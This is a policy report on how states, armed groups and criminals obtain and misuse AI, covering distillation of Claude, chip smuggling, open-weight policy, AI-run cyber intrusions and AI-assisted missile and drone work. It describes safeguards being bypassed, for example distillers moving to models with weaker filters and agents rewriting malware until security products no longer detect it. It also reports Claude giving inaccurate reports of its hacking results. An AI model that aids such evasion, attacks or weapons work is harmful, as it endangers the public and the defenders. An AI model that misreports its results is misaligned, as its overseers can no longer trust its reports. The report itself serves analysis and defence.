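Anthropic attributes unauthorised distillation of Claude (training other models on its answers) in 2026 to seven Chinese companies. For five of them it published the number of exchanges it observed:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
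| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are rough, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover all 92 days. Even so, they show that DeepSeek's campaign was more intense than its total suggests. SenseTime instead bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself.

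None of the seven is a rogue state or an armed group, and few such actors could do what they did. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it also needed chips and engineers to train a new model on the answers it collected. North Korea or a militia can more easily wait for the finished model and download it. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, and Ollama, one of the programs on Kimsuky's machines, can run models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. A model made this way lacks Claude's safeguards, because distillation copies the original model's abilities but not the filters around it. In Anthropic's own experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges used to train them contained little about those subjects.

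Providers can make distillation harder, but those attempting it can switch to less protected models, including competitors' models. A model's step-by-step reasoning is the most useful material for distillation, so Anthropic now shows users only a summary of it. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its data. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

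Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot examine the account records behind its attributions. Its experiments show that distillation can transfer a lot of ability, but they do not show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's progress came from Claude and how much from the Chinese labs' own research. In a joint letter described by CEPA, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies rejected the charge that Kimi is based on stolen material and defended distillation as a technique that every major lab uses. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate when the owner of the teacher model consents. The two sides still disagree about what governments should do when the owner does not consent, and the signatories favour targeted legal and commercial remedies over restrictions on the technique.

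### Smuggled chips

Training a powerful model, as opposed to just running one, requires large numbers of advanced chips. Supporters of nonproliferation for AI therefore want governments to control these chips as they control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owner said, and the chips could report their location or stop working without regular authorisation. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

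People smuggle AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some of them bound for China. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If someone gathered 5,000 of them in one place and ran each at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the best models of 2023, would then take about two months. A smuggling ring of that size could therefore supply a serious but dated training programme.

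Other kinds of restricted goods already reach sanctioned buyers through third countries. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to seek German-made sensors through a Chinese distributor. The manager's briefings used the term "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction" for the country in between. North Korea has long evaded United Nations sanctions on coal and oil. Chips are much easier to hide than coal, but a large computing centre needs a lot of electricity, and satellites can spot it.

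Controls on chips are much less useful against actors who only want to run a model. Chips ship in the millions, and nobody can expect inspectors to find every missing dozen. Enriched uranium is easier to control because it has few civilian buyers and a bomb needs a known minimum quantity. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. An actor may not even need to own any. According to Anthropic, a group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones trained a model on a rented machine. Export rules for hardware do not stop that unless the companies that rent out machines also check their customers.

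### Help from a friendly state

A friendly government can provide chips, engineers, and access to its own companies' hosted models, which is almost everything the other routes provide. An armed group may not need to obtain AI separately if its patron sends it drones with the software already installed. This support makes the recipient dependent on its supplier. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to the earlier spread of Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and argues that China gives away the models' parameters to sell the products around them and control the resulting dependency.

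This dependence gives a patron only limited control. Beijing cannot take back a model that Iran has already downloaded, but it can withhold chips, cloud services and newer versions. A patron therefore has the most influence over clients that need large computing projects, and very little over those that only want to run an older model.

Relying on AI companies in a friendly country can also be less private than it seems. An IT worker who handled data from a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence sent requests to DeepSeek. DeepSeek passed them to Claude without telling him, which exposed working login details for a Russian government database to Anthropic, an American company. Moonshot did the same with surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic assessed was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A cautious government would keep its secrets on its own machines, a conclusion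 Kimsuky may already have reached.

### What providers can and cannot see

Reports from AI companies contain evidence that was hard to get before, because a provider can read what weapons engineers asked for, what went wrong and what they tried next. Investigators used to reconstruct weapons programmes from captured hardware and shipping records, often years later.

An AI provider sees only its own users and publishes only some of the misuse it catches. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones, so they don't show how common misuse is. When it looked at a wider sample, covering 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published cases also probably overrepresent careless people, since Anthropic says overt malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated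 user. Its commercial interests are another reason for caution, although it also admitted several failures of its own safeguards, which pure advertising would have left out.

In *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (The Washington Institute, November 2026), the analyst Hamdi Malik points out that Anthropic could detect Iranian misuse of Claude, but no company is watching when Iran runs an open-weight model on its own systems. He uses the Claude cases to infer how Iran may be using open models. This is reasonable, because the same organisations presumably have the same goals whichever model they use, but the cases do not show how much Iran uses open models or how well they work for it.

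The gap also makes trends in the published cases hard to interpret. In a hypothetical example, 100 hostile groups use AI, 60 through hosted models and 40 on their own machines. Providers catch half of the 60 and report 30 cases. The next year, stricter identity checks drive 40 of the 60 to open-weight models. Providers catch half of the remaining 20 and report 10 cases. Reported cases have fallen by two thirds, but all 100 groups still use AI. The stricter checks may still be worthwhile if the groups that switched now have weaker models.

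Outsiders sometimes learn about local use by investigating an attack or seizing a computer. Genians could study Kimsuky's experiments because the group ran them on the same servers as its attacks, which a more careful group would have avoided.

### The argument over open weights

Because anyone can copy a published model for free, many disputes about access concern whether developers should publish powerful models at all. The case for publishing them is substantial. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, notes that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build frontier models. With open models, they can adapt a good one to their own language or field without depending on a foreign company's permission, which can disappear overnight, as the June shutdown showed. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses this concern as AI sovereignty.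 The privacy that attracts Kimsuky also matters to legitimate users, such as hospitals that want help with patient records but have good reason to keep them off someone else's servers.

Supporters of openness add that an American ban would mainly help China. Schiffer argues that if American companies stopped publishing models, users would turn to Chinese ones. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models may already be losing ground to the cheaper open alternative. This argument suits companies that sell chips or publish models, several of which signed the joint letter, but it may still be correct. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous, and that assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release makes more sense than trying to keep public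 information from particular countries.

However, a developer cannot recall a published model if it later turns out to have a dangerous ability. The benefits of openness may easily outweigh the harm if the ability is minor, but they are much less likely to do so if the model can guide a novice through work that now requires an expert virologist.

Uplift helps to settle some of this disagreement. A new open model adds little danger if people can already download one that is just as capable, so banning the fifth such model would sacrifice real benefits for almost no security. The first open model to cross a dangerous threshold adds more danger, because hostile actors previously had no comparable model that they could use unobserved. Objections to a general ban are therefore weak objections to a narrow rule about the first model to cross such a threshold. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond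 the binary* takes a similar position, that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk.

American law has mostly not restricted published models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that placed export controls on certain closed models but exempted any with public parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The ways that states and armed groups obtain AI suggest where those might be. Governments can act before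 publication, while the developer still has the only copy, limit the supply of chips and rented computers that large models need, and help developers protect unpublished models from theft. Keeping out terrorists and disloyal employees seems achievable, but keeping out the best intelligence services would be far harder and could drive away the foreign researchers American labs rely on.

International bodies are further behind. In August 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project to map how malicious actors could obtain AI and to test whether existing arms control could help (UNIDIR, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). More than a year later, Lopez Conte found in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026) that policy still had not kept pace with the technology.

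One proposal is an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would achieve little without China, whose companies publish the best open models. China might well agree, because an epidemic started by terrorists would threaten Chinese cities as much as American ones, and the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated on nuclear proliferation for similar reasons. But the ban would be more fragile than a nuclear agreement, which can survive a few violations involving small amounts of material, because a single published model could be copied by everyone.

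## Cyberattacks for espionage, money and sabotage

Hacking is the best-documented hostile use of AI, partly because AI companies can watch some of it as it happens. Hackers break into computers mainly to spy, steal money or commit sabotage, and each affects international stability differently. Spying rarely causes a crisis on its own, because almost every government does it and expects its rivals to do the same. Theft can pay for weapons, but few governments would go to war over it. Sabotage, which means damaging systems or shutting them down, is the most likely to bring a military response. All three start with the same kind of break-in, so a victim who finds an intruder early may mistake a spy for a saboteur preparing for war.

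### Which parts of an intrusion AI carries out

Attackers first look for targets and weak points. They get in, often with a stolen password or a fraudulent email, and then move from the first computer they control to more valuable ones. Finally, they copy data or do damage. They try to avoid detection throughout. Until recently, people ran most of these steps by hand, using programs that each did one narrow job.

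AI agents, models that can operate other software on their own, can now carry out the whole sequence. Many attackers use ready-made packages called agentic offensive frameworks, which security researchers wrote to test their clients' defences. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the operator only has to set a goal. The system plans the attack, carries it out with hacking tools and adjusts the plan as results come in, often against many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The table shows how attackers divided the work in cases that Anthropic described in September 2026.

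| Stage | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanned networks and listed people to deceive | Chose which organisations to attack |
| Getting in | Ran fraudulent email campaigns | Refined the agents' instructions |
| Moving through the network | Ran commands and collected more passwords | Set general goals, often without understanding the network |
| Taking data | Copied and sorted it | Reviewed it, then used it for spying or extortion |
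| Avoiding detection | Altered tools that security products had recognised | Designed the system that did this |

Most malicious users do less than this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The holders of 574 accounts (69 per cent) asked Claude to help them develop tools, mostly malware. The holders of only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most therefore used AI to prepare for attacks, and the few who used it during a break-in had the highest risk scores.

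The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all malicious users. But the rise is consistent with Anthropic's later cases, in most of which AI carried out or coordinated the attack.

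### Spying

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

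That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. People still decided whom to attack, when to move from scouting to breaking in, and what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Guru and colleagues nevertheless gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 known hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did, but it stood out because the hackers had built software that let Claude link the stages without waiting for instructions.

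By 2026 a Russian operation had automated still more. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and considers its own identification consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the actor's plans or preliminary scans, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" them all. The confirmed thefts included emails from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

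GTG-20006 also automated its response to detection. Security companies usually stop malware by recognising it, which forces the attacker to spend time and money on a replacement. This actor's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools and, if so, altered and rebuilt them until the products no longer did. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". The method works best against products that look for known files. Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying an entire mailbox, which rewriting the malware does not hide.

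Stealing drone technology was more serious than routine eavesdropping because it could help Russia on the battlefield. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so although the theft may have made the war worse for Ukraine, it is hard to see how it would have started a new one.

Another of Anthropic's espionage cases is harder to classify. A group of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates in Hunan, targeted about 50 organisations and used AI agents to search for unknown flaws in security equipment. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and some of the group's agents ran unattended. The group collected foreign military documents of the kind that Chinese intelligence would want. But it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence unit, and one member was interviewing for a hacking job at a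 Chinese security company. The group may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or just building up a collection of valuable flaws.

### Theft

North Korea steals more money by hacking than any other state. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in December 2025 that North Korean hackers had taken $2.02 billion that year and at least $6.75 billion in all. About $1.5 billion of the 2025 total came from a single theft in February, from the exchange Bybit, so the annual figures depend heavily on whether one large attack succeeds. By comparison, South Korea's central bank puts the North's economy at very roughly $30 billion a year. The regime keeps less than it steals, since it must pay people to launder the money and cannot always turn cryptocurrency into cash.

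North Korea probably spends much of the money it steals online on weapons. In 2024, United Nations sanctions experts reported one government's estimate that hacking and other illicit online activity paid for about 40 per cent of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, and the government that made it has its own sources and interests. Even if the true share is half as large, the thefts weaken sanctions considerably.

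AI probably does not explain the size of the biggest thefts. Chainalysis originally estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $1.7 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. The hackers were already very good at deceiving employees of cryptocurrency companies. AI can help them write to more people in better English, and Kimsuky's local models suggest that North Korean services want to use it more widely. So far, though, it seems to have added only modestly to what they could already do.

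The benefit of AI is much clearer in North Korea's other scheme, in which IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies and send most of their pay to the regime. UN experts estimated that the scheme brings in between $250 million and $600 million a year. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 US companies. She kept their work laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Her operation brought in more than $17 million.

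The regime used to need workers with years of technical training and reasonably good English. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some North Korean workers seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, yet had passed interviews and kept their jobs. The supply of trained people therefore limits the scheme less than it once did. A worker inside a company can also steal its data or let other hackers in, and the usual defences against break-ins do not help much because the employer has given the worker a password.

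Criminals without a state behind them have made similar gains. Anthropic banned people it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one case, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These tokens let software into an account without a password. In another case, they started with one stolen token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

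Theft can also give criminals the means for sabotage. After breaking into an energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They wanted a ransom, but if the claim was true, they could presumably have sold that control to someone who wanted to commit sabotage.

### How damage spreads beyond the target

Two attacks in 2017, both before the present AI models, show how badly an attacker can misjudge the reach of its weapon. In May, hackers working for North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded $300 or more, and copied itself to other machines by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts and forced the cancellation of thousands of appointments. A British security researcher,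 Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. WannaCry did great damage but made little money for the hackers, who collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

NotPetya, in June, was sabotage disguised as extortion. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update of an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it then spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the American drug maker Merck also suffered heavy damage. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Some of it was in Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft reported an attack on the day of the outbreak.

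Both programs used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret until someone stole and published the agency's method of exploiting it. Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before WannaCry, but many of the victims had not installed it.

An AI agent could in principle be more careful than a self-copying program such as WannaCry, which spreads to any computer with the flaw it exploits. An agent can read a network's files, recognise that the network belongs to a hospital, and leave. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and on how closely someone supervises it. A single operator running agents against 1,000 networks cannot follow them all, and may not learn that one has attacked a hospital until the news reports it. WannaCry suggests that an attacker who wants only money can accidentally cause an international emergency.

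### Whether skill still separates states from individuals

Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It cites a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, and entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. The attacks lasted a month and used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic believes such a campaign would have required a team of specialists a year earlier.

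The study of banned accounts supports this statistically. Guru and colleagues removed skill from their risk score and compared skill with the rest of the score, which covered how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score.

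This result is narrower than Anthropic's claim. As Guru and colleagues point out, the score measures how worrying an account's use of AI was and does not predict whether the attack would succeed. An amateur who asks AI for help operating inside a company's network can score as high as a professional and still fail more often. A proper test of the claim would compare how many victims amateurs and professionals breached with the same tools.

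Officials also differ on how much skill attackers need when they use AI. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a 13 November alert in which the FBI said that ARTEX, the most widely discussed of the hacking frameworks, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets. However, according to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the danger from AI uncovering new flaws to "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Both statements can be true if AI makes it easy to run attacks with existing methods but experts are still better at finding new ones.

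States also have advantages over lone hackers other than skill. They can recruit insiders, wait years for the right moment, and protect their hackers from arrest. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of an Iranian plant, which is difficult to get remotely. But a lone hacker can now do much of what used to identify a state. This makes attribution harder, because investigators can no longer treat a polished attack as a sign of government work.

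### The rise since September 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarises its explanation: attackers are combining free hacking frameworks with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. A week later CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) disclosed that the agency, which protects American civilian networks, had responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns around the world since at least October, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

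ARTEX accounts for much of this activity. It became publicly available in July 2026, and hackers were misusing it by August. Its developer withdrew it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the public internet between June and late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of attackers is unknown.

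More reliable figures are available for a few campaigns. Financially motivated attackers used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI's November alert. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, compromised a software supplier and then tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that another China-based group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

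Nine out of 200 is a success rate of at most 4.5 per cent. That would be poor if each attempt took a skilled team a week, but it may be excellent if the attempts take almost no resources and the nine include a foreign ministry. Attacks that take few resources can therefore do more harm in total even when each is less likely to succeed, which is easy to miss when assessing attacks one at a time.

The increase seems real, since three agencies reported more incidents and several companies identified the same tools, but its size is mostly guesswork. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that companies that investigate break-ins told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more of them over the past month than the year before. These firms sell help to victims, and they counted all breaches, not only those involving AI. Greig also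 lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice and at the CIA, but investigators have not publicly tied all of them to AI. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected, and its alert does not separate failed attempts from break-ins.

### Whether attackers have damaged infrastructure

Attackers can sabotage power stations and water plants through their industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start pumps. In August 2026 American agencies warned of an "active threat" to controllers made by Siemens, from unidentified attackers who were using scripts written by AI. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were at the stage of reconnaissance and capability development. The agencies warned that breakdowns and damaged equipment could follow, but did not report any.

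A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests that AI is capable of more. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models attacking industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one scenario they went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Real plants also have operators who may notice a problem and mechanical safety devices that a hacker cannot switch off remotely. But the test does undermine the old assumption that these systems are safe because few people understand them. The need for specialist knowledge used to put off many attackers, according to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure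 Threats* (Alspach, 2026).

There is less public evidence of actual harm. The NCSC said that some of the recent attacks caused downtime, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). Downtime can be serious, but it is different from physical damage such as a burnt-out generator. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials attributed most of the November outages in American government and Microsoft systems to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

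As of early December 2026, attackers using AI have entered infrastructure companies and prepared tools for industrial controls, but no government has publicly confirmed that they destroyed equipment or caused a long blackout. Cyberattacks can cut power even without modern AI, as Russian hackers did to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. Some scepticism about warnings is still reasonable, because officials have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" for decades. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to its announcement *Cyber chief*.

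Governments may also know of damage they have kept secret, and an intruder who plans to disrupt a power company during a future crisis has good reason to do nothing visible now. The lack of confirmed destruction is therefore weak evidence that attackers are unable to cause it.

### Faster and cheaper, but mostly not new

The NCSC says that the recent attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents use ordinary tools available to a typical attacker. It believes standard precautions could prevent nearly everything it has seen. CISA likewise finds that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques. This fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

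The agencies' view describes most of the attacks, but not all. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers may have used the Cairn framework to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into Asian universities. The French-speaking activist also exploited an undocumented flaw, and the students in Hunan confirmed several in their own laboratory. Such cases could become more common as models improve.

AI can also help attackers find old weaknesses faster, so an organisation can become much less safe without changing anything. Many organisations have been careless for years without suffering for it, because attackers had limited time and looked elsewhere. The NCSC warns that AI can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

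Defenders are also using AI to find flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. This is consistent with the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later, because those attacks largely involved neglected weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

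Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it corrects, so users need to install it before attackers can exploit that flaw. In a hypothetical example, attackers need 20 days after a repair is published to exploit the flaw, and a company takes 30 days to install the repair, so the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. If the company also uses AI to test and install the repair within three days, it is exposed for only two days, compared with 10 when neither side had AI. But a water plant that can stop its machines for updates only once a year could be exposed for up to 364 days.

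The offence-defence balance in cyberspace differs between victims. A large cloud company can update its systems in hours, while a small utility may have old equipment and no security staff. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Defenders have a temporary advantage because current attack frameworks send bursts of requests that a monitored network can easily detect, though the NCSC expects that future versions may be harder to spot.

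Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds before it is over, and a security team that meets every morning will be too late to stop an intrusion that takes three hours. The FBI recommends letting software cancel stolen passwords and disconnect infected computers automatically, with people reviewing its decisions afterwards. This is sensible in an office, but in a power station, disconnecting the wrong computer could cause the outage that the attacker wanted. Operators of plants where a fast attack would do the most harm therefore also have the most reason to keep a person in charge of the response.

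## Missiles, drones and targeting

Unlike hacking, which requires little more than a computer, developing a missile or an attack drone involves building and testing hardware. AI can do much of the desk work in a weapons programme, but it cannot supply the fuel, the machine tools or the test range. How much it helps a small state or an armed group therefore depends on how hard the physical work is, and that work is far harder for a ballistic missile than for a small drone.

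### What AI can and cannot replace

A guided weapon needs software to track its position, keep it stable and steer it. Few engineers can write this software well, and sanctioned states and armed groups have trouble hiring them. AI models can now do some of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes six cases of people using Claude for conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

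Models can also do paperwork that office staff would otherwise do, which matters because weapons programmes need approval and money. The Moscow procurement manager who was looking for German sensors had Claude and other software collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merge the spreadsheets. A user in China, whom Anthropic associates with a defence manufacturer, produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would.

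The physical work is much harder to hand over to AI. A rocket motor has to burn evenly, and the electronics have to survive the launch. Engineers test both by building and firing rockets, often many times. This takes tacit knowledge as well as materials that governments restrict.

In a hypothetical example, a ballistic missile takes 12 months of software work followed by 48 months of building and testing. If AI cuts the software work to two months, the programme shortens from 60 months to 50, or by 17 per cent. A small attack drone built from commercial parts might need the same 12 months of software work but only three months of assembly and testing. The same reduction in software work would shorten that programme from 15 months to five, or by two thirds. Real programmes do both kinds of work at the same time, so AI would shorten the missile programme by even less.

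### A missile cell in northern Yemen

The engineers in northern Yemen whom Anthropic caught were working on three weapons. One was a guided rocket with a flight computer of roughly the kind found in a phone. Another was a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles, including a version meant to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. The engineers ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests.

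Anthropic does not say whom the engineers worked for. The obvious candidates are the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen and has its own missile forces, but the engineers' location alone does not prove it. Two thousand kilometres is about the distance from northern Yemen to central Israel, which the Houthis have already hit with missiles of Iranian origin or design. If the engineers did work for the Houthis, their main aim was to be able to design such weapons without Iran, rather than to gain a longer range. That ability would weaken Iran's influence over the movement.

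Only the guided rocket is known to have reached a field test, and that test apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, since a bad motor can make a rocket fail as easily as a programming error can. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, but the group kept its offline simulation software. Engineers can use a simulator to try changes without firing a rocket each time, but its predictions are only as good as the measurements they put into it, which come from real tests.

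The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of the case, "Expect more of this", and argued that AI spreads expertise to everyone, which is usually good but sometimes not (Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*). Clive Robinson, a commenter on his blog, objected that guiding a drone or rocket with a phone is a group project for second-year undergraduates, and that plenty of free software already exists. He is probably right about basic flight control, so AI may add little there for people who already have engineering training. However, hitting a target is harder than flying straight, and the engineers in Yemen asked Claude for the kind of help that a student team would get from teachers after a crash.

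### A drone swarm designed to select people

In one of the Russian cases, the developers wanted to build a swarm of small drones that would find targets, fly into them and explode. An AI model on board could choose the targets and order the detonation without a human decision. One of its target categories was "person". The team trained its image-recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". It repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for its demonstration strikes.

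Anthropic judges that they were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, and not part of the Russian state. They claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Work began in mid-May 2026. By the time of the ban, the team had tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew.

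Developers have a practical reason to remove the human pilot, who loses control of a drone steered by video if the enemy jams the radio link. This often happens in the last few hundred metres of flight. But software that recognises people cannot necessarily distinguish a soldier from a medic or a farmer. Footage of combat contains far more soldiers than farmers, so a system trained on it could easily perform worse in an inhabited village than its developers expect.

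The case also suggests that such a team can look ordinary. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group were used only for normal freelance work. A few programmers who take on military jobs between civilian ones are much harder for foreign intelligence services to notice than a state arms factory, which has an address and a payroll they can watch. Such programmers could also sell the same software to an armed group.

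### Targeting material on the US Navy

Finding targets for weapons has traditionally taken trained analysts. *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) describes a user who had Claude build software to collect public information about American naval forces and turn it into "targeting handbooks". The handbooks included names of US personnel taken from military photo captions, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The user also had Claude research known security flaws in satellite terminals and other equipment used aboard ships.

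Anthropic says only that the user had an "Iran-nexus", which is looser than calling them an agent of the Iranian government. It does not say which ships or bases the user studied. The work got as far as recommendations and reference material, and nothing published connects it to an attack. The timing was still sensitive, because American destroyers had been operating near the Iranian coast in April 2026 as they prepared to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

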